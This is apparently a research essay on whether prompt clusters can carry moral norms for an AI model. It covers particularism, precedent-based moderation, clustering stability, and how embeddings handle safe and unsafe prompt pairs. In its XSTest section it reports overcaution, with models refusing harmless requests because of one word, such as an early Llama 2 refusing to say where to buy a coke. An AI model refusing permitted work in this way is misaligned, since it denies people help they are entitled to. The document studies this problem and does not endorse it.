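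The most prominent argument for the view is holism about reasons, the idea that a fact which counts in favor of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it. At a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet, and in a fire it may be no reason either way.

The twelve prompts contain a similar example. In prompt 7, a 15-year-old girl doesn't want antidepressants, and her refusal is a reason to slow down. In prompt 12, a girl who is failing math begs not to go back to school. If someone is hurting her there, her plea is a strong reason to keep her at home. If she has fallen behind and dreads the next test, staying home may make the fear worse, and her plea may count in favor of helping her return soon. Under a norm such as "Give weight to what the child wants", the child's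 wish always counts in favor of granting it.

Particularists don't expect exceptions to solve the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with killing. A principle against killing needs an exception for self-defense, and that exception needs its own exception for people who use far more force than the attack calls for. The discipline norm could run into the same problem. If the panel added "unless the writer is the one being punished", the exception would cover a girl who writes that her parents have sent her to her room for hitting her brother and asks how to make up with him, even though fair limits are exactly what she needs to hear about.

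Particularism is a stronger claim than the advice to pay attention to circumstances. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that many writers confuse the two. Almost everyone agrees that details matter, and a developer who agrees can write more detailed norms. Particularism threatens the clustering project only if no amount of detail would be enough.

There are good reasons to doubt that. Holism is the view that any reason *could* count differently in another case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is compatible with some reasons never doing so. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues against the stronger version, which allows no invariant reasons. It is hard to think of a case in which an animal's suffering doesn't count against the action that causes it. Crisp also argues that Dancy's examples involve reasons that aren't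 ultimate. This reply works for the child's plea in prompt 12. The plea matters because of what it shows about her welfare, and her welfare always counts in the same direction. A norm that refers to danger or suffering is therefore much less open to the holist's objection than one that refers to wishes, punishments or rules.

### Whether moral categories have a shape

Some particularists also claim that moral categories are shapeless in descriptive terms, meaning that nothing describable without moral language unites the acts in a category and sets them apart from other acts. Cruel acts, for example, might include locking a child in a room, mocking a classmate in a group chat and staying silent when someone needs comfort. If these particularists were right, clustering would fail, because software that groups texts by descriptive features could not bring the cruel acts together under any choice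 of seed or granularity. It would put the message about the locked room with others about discipline and the message about the group chat with others about school.

The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied with an argument about learning, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out step by step. They begin with a premise that nearly all sides accept: two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some natural, nonmoral way. It follows that anything exactly like a right action in all natural respects is also right. Let $M$ stand for "right" and let $N$ stand for a huge list of complete natural descriptions, $N_1$ or $N_2$ or $N_3$ and so on, one for each way in which an action can be right. Then

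$$(x)(Nx \rightarrow Mx)$$

which means that every action matching a description on the list is right. This alone isn't a moral principle. The list could be endless and full of irrelevant detail, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that such a list explains nothing.

People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it competently to actions they have never encountered. They can't have memorized the list, so the descriptions on it must share a pattern that people pick up; otherwise nobody could learn the word. Moral categories must therefore have a shape, and the connection between that shape and the word is a principle.

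Dancy answers that people can learn a word even if the things it applies to share no common feature. He appeals to the prototype theory of concepts, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. Birds typically fly and have feathers, but penguins don't fly and some chicks have no feathers. People learn what is typical of birds and count a penguin as a bird because it has enough of those features. They could learn "right" in the same way.

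Dancy's answer may save particularism, but it removes most of the reason to think clustering is hopeless. If people recognize right actions by their resemblance to typical ones, right actions follow a loose pattern, and software that compares texts with typical examples might follow it too. Jackson, Pettit and Smith don't establish much more than that, since a learnable pattern needn't be simple. The results from *Policy Maps* suggest something similar. The ten concepts in that test included "animal cruelty" and "war crimes and atrocities", which are not neutral descriptions. Averaged over all ten, a language model that had only a definition and perhaps a few examples agreed with human readers nearly as well as they agreed with each other, though the average doesn't show how well the model did on those two.

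A particular clustering method can still miss patterns that are learnable. K-means draws straight boundaries in a space produced by someone else's model, and a moral category may be scattered across that space in many small pieces. Enough clusters could cover the pieces, but a panel would have to write a norm for each, and none of those norms would help with a piece that nobody had found yet.

### Collecting cases instead of norms

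Few people propose to judge every prompt from scratch. In practice, the case-by-case view means collecting judgments about particular cases to guide later ones. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), also funded by a grant from OpenAI, worked out how to build such a collection. They wanted it to complement written principles, not replace them.

They start with a small set of real questions. For legal advice they gathered 33, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users describes how the company sells user data and runs ads, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

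In six online workshops, 20 legal experts then discussed which kinds of answers would be appropriate and which facts their opinions depended on. For the game company, these facts included where it operates, what kind of data it collects, whether its advertisers also collect data, and whether any users are minors.

Next, a language model (GPT-4) writes variations on a case by changing its details along one of the experts' dimensions. For the advertisers, it wrote one version in which they collect no data, one in which they collect data separately, and one in which they share it with the company. Finally, members of the public read five kinds of answer to each case, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and rate how appropriate and how harmful each one is. They can also edit cases that make no sense.

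Applied to prompt 4, the method might produce one version in which a parent asks whether to lock the door, another in which a neighbor reports it, and a third in which the child is 19. The public's ratings would then show whether the writer's role changes which kind of answer is right. Feng and colleagues illustrate their process with examples but don't test whether a model with such a repository gives better answers. The process also needs a list of general features that tend to matter, which strict particularists distrust.

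### Precedents in place of norms

Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether past cases guide decisions better than rules in *Case Law Grounding*. In their method, software first retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's. A person or a language model then reads each one and marks it as a precedent or as not applicable. The decision follows from the verdicts in the precedents. The precedents are binding, so the reader can reject a past case as different but can't accept it and then decide the other way.

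They tried this on two tasks. In the first, members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the second, two groups of people rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5. Both groups had often seen toxic posts, but only one had been a target of them. In a comparison condition, people and models got written rules instead of cases. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done, in the first task, or the group's average rating, in the second. The table shows the gain in accuracy from using cases instead of rules, in percentage points.

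| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large in four of the five groups, but the comparison favored the cases. The two toxicity groups had the same written rules, which couldn't reflect any difference between them, while each group's precedents came from its own ratings. The human test was also small, with 30 comments from r/AmItheAsshole, 20 from r/Games and ten from r/Coronavirus. Accuracy here means agreement with past practice, so if moderators had treated some users unfairly, the most accurate method would have repeated the unfairness.

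The exception matters because r/AmItheAsshole is about conflicts between people, so its subject is the closest to the twelve prompts. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are lenient, which leaves less for precedents to clarify. But the task was to judge whether comments should stay up, not who was right in the conflict, so the result is weak evidence about moral questions.

Participants also gave a final decision of their own after reading the past cases, without having to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not measurably more accurate than decisions under written rules. Free decisions did better than the rules only in r/AmItheAsshole, by 20 points. In most groups, then, past cases helped only when participants had to follow them, which is a difficulty for the view that each case should be judged entirely on its own merits.

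With precedents, a prompt near a boundary no longer has to fall on one side of it, as it does with clusters, because each prompt has its own neighborhood. For prompt 9, about the boy suspended for fighting, the software could retrieve cases about punishment and cases about school, and a reader could use both. Retrieval also needs no random starting centers, so its results don't depend on a seed.

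Some of the problems with clustering remain. The embedding model still determines which cases are close, and the number of cases retrieved matters as the number of clusters did. Accuracy stopped improving at about three cases for one group and at about ten for another, and Chen and Zhang found no single number that suited every group. With very few cases, the retrieved set often contained no precedent that would have led to the right decision. Chance also still affects which precedents are available, because Chen and Zhang drew them from a random tenth of each dataset.

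Prompt 4 is again the hard case. Its nearest neighbors are probably messages from parents about talking back and punishment. A careful reader would mark them all as not applicable, which is better than following a parents' norm and leaves a record that an auditor can check, but the reader would then have no precedent to follow. The method fails if no one notices the relevant difference, because a careless reader, or a language model that attends mainly to the topic, would accept these messages as precedents and be bound by the wrong answers.

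Lawyers partly solve this problem by searching for precedents with indexes that record legally important facts. Chen and Zhang use embeddings because no such index exists for prompts. A developer could build one from the dimensions that experts name in workshops like those of Feng and colleagues. If the index recorded who is writing and who is at risk, a search for cases like prompt 4 would return other messages from children in danger. But someone would have to choose to record those two facts, which is very similar to drawing a boundary around the children's messages.

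## How much do clusters change with the seed, the embedding model and the granularity?

A developer who attaches norms to clusters needs to know how many prompts would get a different norm after a morally irrelevant change, such as a new seed. Researchers have measured the effects of such changes mostly on short texts other than prompts, including social media profiles, forum titles and support tickets, and have usually tested one kind of change at a time.

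### The random seed

*Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models* (Miller and Alexander, 2024) sorted 38,639 Twitter profiles into ten clusters. The profiles were at most 160 characters long and belonged to users who had recently mentioned Donald Trump. The paper compared LDA, a classic topic model that works from word counts, with two embedding methods. Doc2vec learns embeddings from the profiles themselves, while MiniLM is a small language model trained on a much larger body of text. The embeddings were then grouped with a Gaussian mixture model, which resembles k-means but allows clusters of different shapes and sizes.

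Each method was run with 50 seeds, and the adjusted mutual information (AMI) was calculated for every pair of runs. Thirty-nine people also named and rated clusters from each method, along with clusters filled at random.

| Method | Mean AMI between runs | Standard deviation | Reviewers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.25 | 0.02 | Better than random clusters |
| Doc2vec | 0.91 | 0.07 | Worse than random clusters |
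| MiniLM | 0.79 | 0.09 | Best of the three |

The LDA runs had so little in common that a cluster with a norm written for it would often have no clear counterpart in the next run. The embedding methods were much more consistent between runs. Their scores group around roughly three values, which may mean that the algorithm repeatedly reaches one of about three solutions. Von Luxburg calls this jumping. It is easier to handle than a partition that changes slightly with every run, because a panel could look at three partitions and choose one.

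Doc2vec was the most stable method, but reviewers rated its clusters below random ones. It had picked up features that people barely notice, such as the use of rare words. Theorists had warned that a stable partition can be useless, and this result is an example in real text. The 0.91 figure may also slightly overstate stability, because the seed seems to have changed only the grouping step, not the training of the embeddings.

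AMI is a poor guide to how many people a new seed would affect. Suppose there are ten clusters of equal size. If the seed moved 9% of the texts to other clusters at random, the AMI would be about 0.79. If it instead merged three pairs of clusters and split three others in half, 45% of the texts would end up in a cluster that doesn't match their old one, but the AMI would be higher, at 0.86. A developer should therefore count the prompts whose norm changes rather than rely on the score.

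A follow-up, *Moving Past Single Metrics* (Miller and Alexander, 2025), clustered MiniLM embeddings of 30,000 political profiles, using every number of clusters from one to 20. For each number, the study repeated the clustering with 100 new seeds, 100 random samples of 80% of the profiles, and 100 random selections of 80% of the embedding's 384 dimensions. Agreement with the original partition stayed high under all three changes, and no number of clusters stood out as clearly unsuitable. This is reassuring about the seed, but it means stability gave almost no help in choosing the number of clusters.

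### The embedding model and the language model

Dropping a fifth of the dimensions is a mild test, because the rest still come from the same model. Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski (2026) of Zendesk tried different models in *RAILS*, which describes their system for grouping customer support tickets by topic. They tested it on six public datasets with four language models and three embedding models. They scored each result against categories that people had assigned, using normalized mutual information (NMI), which is like AMI without the correction for chance.

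The choice of language model affected average NMI far more than the choice of embedding model. The average ranged from 64.1 out of 100 with Amazon's Nova Lite to 74.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while changing the embedding model moved it by about one point at most.

This result follows largely from the design of the system, which gives the embedding model a minor role. For each ticket, the software uses embeddings to find the five closest existing labels. A language model then reads 15 tickets together with these candidates and gives each ticket one of the candidate labels, a new label or a mark for meaningless content. Finally, the software merges any new label that is nearly identical to an old one. If the embedding model fails to retrieve the right label, the language model can write it again, and the merging step will usually remove the duplicate. K-means assigns each text by distance alone,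 so it has no later step to correct a text that the embedding model puts in the wrong place.

The finding therefore shouldn't carry over to k-means pipelines, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, ran k-means on embeddings from an older sentence model and from a large language model, with the number of clusters set to the number of human categories. On 4,156 titles from Stack Exchange forums, the ARI with the human categories was 0.16 for the older model's embeddings and 0.34 for the large language model's. On requests to a voice assistant, grouped by intent, it was 0.39 and 0.40. The effect of the embedding model thus varies a lot between datasets. Löwe and Silcock ran each version only once, so chance may account for part of the 0.18 gap on the forum titles, though probably not most of it.

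A pipeline like Clio's is exposed to both choices, because a language model writes the summaries before an embedding model places them.

Both studies compare each result with a reference, not with the other results. If the reference is the three original clusters of the twelve prompts, one run could move prompt 9, about the boy suspended for fighting, from trouble at school to discipline. Another could move prompt 4, sent by the child in the locked room, from discipline to trouble at school. The two runs would get the same score, although they place both prompts differently. Switching embedding models may therefore change which norm a given user gets, even if the average score stays the same.

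In *The Differential Meaning of Models*, Stine and Deitrick (2025) argue more generally that, where there is no neutral standard of correctness, the differences between models are more informative than their performance scores. They treat a model as a source of distances between texts, and each set of distances as an interpretation. Their argument suits prompts with moral content, which have no agreed set of categories. If two embedding models put prompt 4 in different clusters, that disagreement is a useful reason for a person to read it.

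### The order of the data

A developer could avoid embeddings by having a language model group the prompts, but the result then depends on the order in which the model reads them. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, had GPT-4.1 go through 250 conversations from each of several datasets and give each either an existing label or a new one. When they shuffled the conversations, they got different clusters.

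This is probably because the model creates labels from early conversations and then has to fit later ones to them. If prompt 1 comes first, the model may create the label "discipline at home" and later add prompt 4 to it. If prompt 4 comes first, the label may be "children in danger at home", and the parent's question about video games will need a different one.

Soroka and colleagues propose an alternative that starts with k-means, set to produce too many clusters, and has a language model describe the clusters and decide which to merge. This method was much steadier on most of their data, including 1,000 real chats between people and language models. It was less steady on coding help and insurance, where the conversations could reasonably be sorted in two ways. Insurance conversations, for example, can be sorted by type of task or type of business. The instability there reflects a choice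 that someone should make, like the choice between dividing the twelve prompts by topic and dividing them by who is writing. The evidence is thin, however, because they plot two runs for each method and give no stability score.

Oliya and colleagues found that shuffling the texts hardly mattered for their system. It typically changed the NMI by less than a point, and by about three points on the hardest datasets. The two findings are compatible because the instructions in RAILS contain examples of the right level of detail for each dataset, so the first few texts have less influence on it. The NMI also measures agreement with human categories, so it could stay the same even if individual texts moved between clusters.

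### The number of clusters

When a developer asks for more clusters, the old ones may split neatly or the whole partition may rearrange itself. Miller and Alexander introduced a measure called proportional stability to tell these apart. For each cluster $A$ in the finer partition $F$, it finds the largest share of members that came from a single cluster $B$ in the coarser partition $G$, and averages those shares:

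$$\text{PS} = \operatorname*{mean}_{A \in F}\; \max_{B \in G}\; \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

A score of 1 means that each finer cluster drew all its prompts from a single parent cluster. For example, the twelve prompts might go from three clusters to four, with a new cluster containing prompts 5 and 11, which both concern ADHD. One came from the medication cluster and the other from the cluster about trouble at school, so the new cluster scores 0.5. The other three score 1, and the average is 0.88.

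On the Twitter profiles, the average stayed above 0.8 for most steps between one and 20 clusters. Only eight of about 200 clusters drew less than half their members from one parent. A group of profiles with words such as "MAGA" and "Patriot" persisted as the number of clusters rose from six to 11, while another cluster drew only 26% of its members from its largest parent. The AMI between neighboring partitions was about 0.7 to 0.8, close to the figure for a change of seed in the earlier study, so some of the movement may come from the algorithm reaching a different solution and not from the extra cluster.

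If prompts behave the same way, the choice of granularity matters less. A panel could write norms for coarse clusters, apply them to the finer clusters inside, and amend a norm only where a split reveals a problem. But a high score means only that the finer clusters fit inside the coarser ones, whose boundaries may be in the wrong place. The test also used one dataset and one embedding model, and it stopped at 20 clusters, whereas Clio can produce thousands.

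Methods that choose the number of clusters themselves differ greatly. Löwe and Silcock ran three of them on the same texts. TopicGPT and a method by Huang and He use a language model to generate the categories, while BERTopic finds dense regions among embeddings.

| Texts | Human categories | TopicGPT | BERTopic | Huang and He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions | 77 | 5 | 90 | 131 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | 150 | 14 | 166 | 766 |
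| Assistant requests (MASSIVE), by intent | 60 | 15 | 67 | 172 |
| The same requests, by domain | 18 | 12 | 67 | 476 |
| Stack Exchange titles | 121 | 30 | 70 | 2,764 |

A developer would need five norms for the banking questions with TopicGPT and 131 with Huang and He's method. Löwe and Silcock explain that both methods ask a language model to categorize texts without telling it how broad the categories should be.

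The MASSIVE rows also happen to repeat the clustering on the same 2,974 requests, which people had categorized once by intent and once by domain. The two language-model methods used the same instructions both times. BERTopic found 67 clusters each time, but Huang and He's method found 172 and then 476. The difference presumably comes from the order of the texts or from chance in the model's answers.

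Löwe and Silcock's method uses several AI agents to propose, check and revise categories. Without a target, it usually found close to the number of categories that people had used. But on the Stack Exchange titles, it found 35 categories without a target and 117 when given a range around the true number, which also raised its ARI from 0.18 to 0.46. Even an elaborate method may need a person to specify how fine the distinctions should be.

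By contrast, one study of real user prompts seems to have found stable categories. Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026), in *From Images to Tasks*, analyzed 42,617 conversations in which people uploaded images to Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-4o-mini read summaries of a sample in batches and revised a list of the abilities the tasks required, such as reading text in an image or generating code. They built the list three times with a limit of ten categories and three times with a limit of 20, and never got more than ten. They conclude that the runs consistently produced the same ten categories.

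That overstates the agreement between runs, because only one of the six contains all ten categories, even after merging synonyms by hand as Ye and colleagues did. Code generation appears in five runs, data analysis in four and document processing in two. Seven categories appear in every run, but the researchers had supplied six of those as a starting list, so we can learn little about the data from their persistence. The comparison also covers only category names. Two runs could put different conversations in a category called "reasoning".

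### Steady clusters without clear gaps

In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) varied the seed, the embedding model and the number of clusters in one analysis, though with exam questions rather than user prompts. They trained embeddings of questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, to predict which language models would answer each question correctly. They ran k-means with between 37 and 87 clusters, using ten seeds for each number and two underlying text models. Agreement between the clusters and the exam subjects was moderate and barely changed with the seed.

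As with RAILS, agreement with a reference stayed steady, but Yao and colleagues didn't compare the partitions with each other. There is less evidence on user prompts. Soroka and colleagues repeated their clustering of real chats but reported no score, and Ye and colleagues changed the limit on categories but compared only names. None of these studies changes the seed, the embedding model and the granularity together on user prompts, so a developer can't tell from them what share of prompts would get a different norm.

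Yao and colleagues also found that their clusters were poorly separated at every setting. They used the silhouette score, which compares an item's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the item is much closer to its own cluster, and a score near 0 means it is about equally close to both.

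Clusters can be stable but poorly separated. Their boundaries can fall in the same place on each run even if no gap separates the clusters there. In the example from Ben-David and colleagues, items spread evenly along a line form clusters with stable boundaries and no gaps between them. The same can happen with prompts, because k-means centers are averages, and averages of large samples vary little. Most prompts would then stay in the same cluster from run to run, but those near a boundary could switch clusters if it moved slightly.

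It is less certain that prompts form such a continuum. Tamkin and colleagues called their data a continuous manifold after looking at a great many conversations, but this was a remark, not a test result. Ye and colleagues found that 74% of the image conversations involved more than one ability. This shows that the categories overlap, but overlapping categories can still have distinct typical cases.

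Low silhouette scores are weaker evidence against distinct groups than they seem, because even well-separated groups can score near zero when embeddings have many dimensions. For example, two bell-shaped clumps in 384 dimensions, equally spread in every direction and with centers six standard deviations apart, are clearly separate, since only about one item in 700 would be closer to the wrong center. But their average silhouette is only about 0.02, because nearly all of the distance between any two items comes from the hundreds of dimensions in which the clumps don't differ. Real embeddings vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so this effect is milder in practice, but a low score alone can't establish that there are no groups. A high score can also be misleading, since cutting an evenly filled line in the middle gives an average of 0.63 although the line has no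 gap.

If prompts form a continuum, better software won't remove the borderline cases. Prompt 9 might be well inside a cluster when there are three clusters and next to a boundary when there are four, while another parent's message moves away from a boundary. The developer would still have to decide what the model does with messages near a boundary.

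## Does closeness in an embedding space follow moral difference?

Stability tests use the distances between prompts without checking whether those distances reflect moral differences. If they mostly don't, a prompt deep inside a cluster may be as badly placed as one at the edge.

Distances can't be neutral, for a reason that Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, take from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any two things share endlessly many properties. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 100 kilos, less than 101 kilos, and so on. To call two things similar therefore means little until someone specifies in what respect, and for a person or a program the respects are the features that the representation includes. Psychologists often model this with a weighted distance,

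$$d_{ij} = \left[\sum_m w_m \,\lvert x_{im} - x_{jm}\rvert^{\,r}\right]^{1/r}$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of item $i$ on dimension $m$ and $w_m$ is the attention paid to that dimension. People change the weights to suit their purpose. Standard k-means uses $r = 2$ and gives every dimension of the embedding the same weight, so any emphasis in the distances comes from the way someone trained the embedding model, before anyone asked about morality.

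Hahn and Chater also describe how legal cases can match in ways that don't matter. In one accident a car hits a wall, and in another a cyclist rides into a parked car. Both involve a car, but in different roles. Prompts 1 and 4 likewise share a subject but come from people in different roles.

### Clustering 100,000 dilemmas from Reddit

How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly the topics of moral texts correlate with people's judgments about them. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, using r/AmItheAsshole, one of the forums that Chen and Zhang used. People there describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters tag their replies to show whom they blame, and after 18 hours the tag in the highest-scoring comment becomes the verdict.

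The researchers first tried to find categories by hand. Six of them read 20 posts each and wrote their own labels, but they agreed only about 30% of the time, and most posts needed several labels. They then ran LDA, a topic model based on word counts, on 102,998 posts. A statistical score favored about 40 clusters, but several of these were huge and uninformative, so the researchers chose 70.

Three researchers independently named each cluster after seeing its ten most typical words and six of its posts. They chose identical names for 17 clusters and near-synonyms for 41, settled nine by discussion, and found no sensible name for three. Merging clusters with the same name then turned 67 clusters into 47 topics covering 93.5% of the posts. Five clusters became the single topic "family". Merging by name makes sense for a map of topics but would be risky for norms, because nobody checked whether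 the five clusters raised different moral questions.

The researchers next asked 285 people to match posts to topics. Each person read 20 posts and, for each one, picked any number of the four topics the model ranked most probable, or "none of the above". The table shows how often people's choices included the model's top topic, or at least one of its top two.

| Posts and choices | Top topic | Either of the top two |
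|---|---|---|
| Posts used to build the clusters | 65.1% | 83.2% |
| New posts | 59.2% | 81.9% |
| New posts, with two of the four topics picked at random | 68.0% | 88.4% |

The 83.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because people in that condition picked 1.8 topics per post on average, and picking that many at random would include one of the top two up to 77% of the time. The last row is better evidence, since people chose the model's top two topics 68% and 58% of the time but each random topic only about 8% of the time. The topics are clearly recognizable, but the model's ranking of the plausible ones is much less reliable. People were also told not to let their ethical judgment of the poster affect their choice, so the survey measured only whether they recognized the topic.

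Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of topics, such as family and money, their main unit of analysis because most posts seemed to need two topics. Of the 1,081 possible pairs, 396 contain at least 50 posts. A developer who attached norms to pairs would need several hundred norms instead of one for each of the 47 topics.

They also sorted the 47 topics into five broad categories, including identities, processes and events, and remarked that "other carvings are possible". Sex, for example, could be a process or an event. Their comparisons suggest that the topics could be carved differently too. They clustered the same posts with several other methods, including a version of k-means on neural sentence embeddings, the method closest to Clio's. Its clusters agreed least with those from the other methods. One of its clusters, about friends, dating and relationships, overlapped with several of the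 LDA clusters.

### Topics and verdicts

The verdicts on these posts can be used to test whether similar texts receive similar moral judgments. For each of the ten largest topic pairs, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether posts with more words of a certain kind were more likely to receive a verdict against the poster. Words about independence went with favorable verdicts in posts about communication and money, but with unfavorable verdicts in posts about time and work. An embedding that encoded how much a post talked about independence would therefore place posts closer together even when that talk went with opposite verdicts.

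This doesn't seem to be due to chance, though the effects may be small. Of the 500 combinations of word type and topic pair that the researchers display, 112 show a statistically significant correlation, while chance alone would produce about 25. However, they display the 50 word types whose correlations vary most, which makes striking contrasts easier to find.

Nguyen and colleagues also counted words associated with five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the five topics they examined most closely, the concerns were nearly the same in posts that drew blame and posts that didn't. The concerns in the comments that decided the verdict differed from those in the posts. People who wrote about family and religion often appealed to both loyalty and sanctity, while the deciding comments concentrated on sanctity. When a post combined family with money, comments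 blaming the poster appealed to sanctity more often than they did for either topic alone. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that moral reasons don't simply add up, since one topic can change how much a reason raised by another topic matters. Holists make a similar claim about reasons in general.

Word counts are a crude way to measure moral concerns. For 43% of the posts, the winning comment contained no word from the dictionary. One such comment blamed an employer for firing a grieving man without giving him a chance to improve, which is a complaint about fairness.

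The study gives good reason to doubt that a cluster of similar dilemmas can have a single verdict, but much less reason to doubt that it can have a single norm. "Ask who broke an agreement" could be the right norm for every dispute about family and money and still lead to blame in one case and not in another. The discipline norm is riskier because it already comes close to a verdict that the parent should set limits, before the model has taken into account who is writing.

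### Nearly the same words

Pairs of prompts that differ in one important detail provide a more direct test. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. They then created 200 unsafe counterparts by changing as little as possible. A question about killing a Python process, for example, became one about killing a person. They wanted to catch models that refuse harmless requests because of a word, as an early version of Llama 2 did when someone asked where to buy a can of coke. *FalseReject* (2025) extends the idea to 1,100 test prompts that human annotators thought looked sensitive but were safe to answer in a suitable context.

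Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, used the XSTest pairs to test embeddings, after writing another 50 unsafe prompts so that every safe one had its own partner. They measured how similar 11 embedding models made the two members of each pair. Some models give high similarity to almost any two texts, so the researchers adjusted each score by the average similarity of random prompts, $\overline{\cos}$:

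$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos - \overline{\cos}}{1 - \overline{\cos}}$$

A score of 1 means the model places the two prompts in the same direction, and 0 means they are no closer than random prompts. The table shows six of the ten kinds. SBERT-all comes from the same family as Clio's embedding model. LLM2vec-Mistral, which is built from a large language model, was best at separating safe from unsafe prompts in a second test.

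| What makes the safe prompt safe | Safe example | Average of 11 models | SBERT-all | LLM2vec-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It asks about a historical fact | Why Hitler attacked Poland | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| The setting is harmless | Stealing a car in a video game | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| It asks for a definition | What LSD is | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| The target is harmless | Gutting a fish | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
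| A word has two meanings | Buying a can of coke | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The phrase is figurative | Making someone explode with laughter | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The models did best when the safe and unsafe prompts were about different subjects, such as soft drinks and drugs, and worst when the subject stayed the same but the user's attitude changed. In the unsafe version of the question about Poland, for example, the user asks why Hitler was right to attack it. Even LLM2vec-Mistral did poorly on pairs like that. Prompt 4 resembles them because it shares its subject with the parents' questions. But none of the ten kinds changes only who is writing, so the study doesn't test prompt 4's problem directly.

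Whether two prompts end up in the same cluster depends on the number of clusters and the other prompts, as well as on these scores. A fine partition might have a cluster for video games, which would probably separate the question about stealing a car in a game from the questions about real theft. The two questions about Poland don't differ in subject, so a finer partition couldn't separate them on that basis. Better embeddings may help somewhat. In the second test, on 939 unsafe prompts and safe versions of them written by GPT-4, the score fell from 0.68 with the smallest model of one family to 0.60 with the largest, so most of the similarity remained.

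In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce 115 sets of requests that keep the subject fixed and vary the user's purpose. Each set contains a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, along with four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. They argue that a model should help fully with the first version, give limited help with the second, and refuse or redirect the third. Four students checked the sets and judged that the three versions always shared a topic and nearly always had the intended purposes. A reviewer who checked only topics, as Clio's reviewers did, would therefore accept a cluster containing all three versions, even though each calls for a different response.

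Results from Uppaal and colleagues suggest that covering all three with one cautious norm, such as "give only general information", would work badly. They tested 20 models on the ambiguous requests and had a language model grade the answers. It rated 58% of the general answers unsafe, because even an answer without instructions could reveal a useful weakness or mechanism. When a model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task, only 19% of the answers were rated unsafe. The norm would also give people with harmless purposes less help than they should get.

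Having a model read each request instead of using clusters doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models can also react to differences that have no moral importance. In sets of five ambiguous requests with the same purpose and task but different wording, an average of about a quarter of the sets got safe answers to some wordings and unsafe answers to others.

### The same words in different circumstances

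In the XSTest pairs, the important difference is at least present in the text. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the request the same and changes the circumstances, pairing each of 450 problematic requests with one safe and one unsafe context. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. The context clearly affected their judgments (p < 0.0001). A context can include, for example, who is asking and why, according to Sun and colleagues' summary for general readers.

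A small probability doesn't show that the effect is large. The researchers also wrote the contexts to be safe or unsafe, so we can't use the study to estimate how often circumstances change the right answer in ordinary use. The study does show that people don't judge such requests by their wording alone.

The contexts in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) follow contextual integrity, a theory that information should flow in ways that suit the setting. The theory distinguishes the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. In one example, only the recipient changes. A coworker knows about Jordan's chronic illness, and the person asking about it may be a medical specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. The five versions differ by a word or two, so an embedding would probably place them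 close together, but many people would want the coworker to answer the specialist and not the journalist.

The decisive fact is often missing from the message. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "How can I get in shape for a big event?" A sensible answer might recommend eating a little less, which is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

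To measure the effect, they had three leading models answer questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model then rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once for each invented user. GPT-5's answers about health averaged 5.1 without that information, 5.4 for users with low vulnerability, 4.5 for medium and 3.0 for high. Ratings of the other two models' answers followed much the same pattern.

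No people rated the answers, and the instructions for the highly vulnerable profiles called for several serious risks at once, which probably gave the judge strong hints. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but its direction is plausible. In a second study, the researchers added to the prompts either facts that users said they would disclose or facts that professionals considered important for safety. Neither addition fully closed the gap between the two kinds of rating.

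For clusters built from text alone, this sets a limit that no technical improvement can remove. Identical texts get identical embeddings, so they fall into the same cluster whatever the seed or the number of clusters. Suppose that a share $q$ of the people who send a certain text need one answer and the rest need another. If the norm leads to one of these answers, the share of people who get the wrong one is at least

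$$\min(q,\, 1-q)$$

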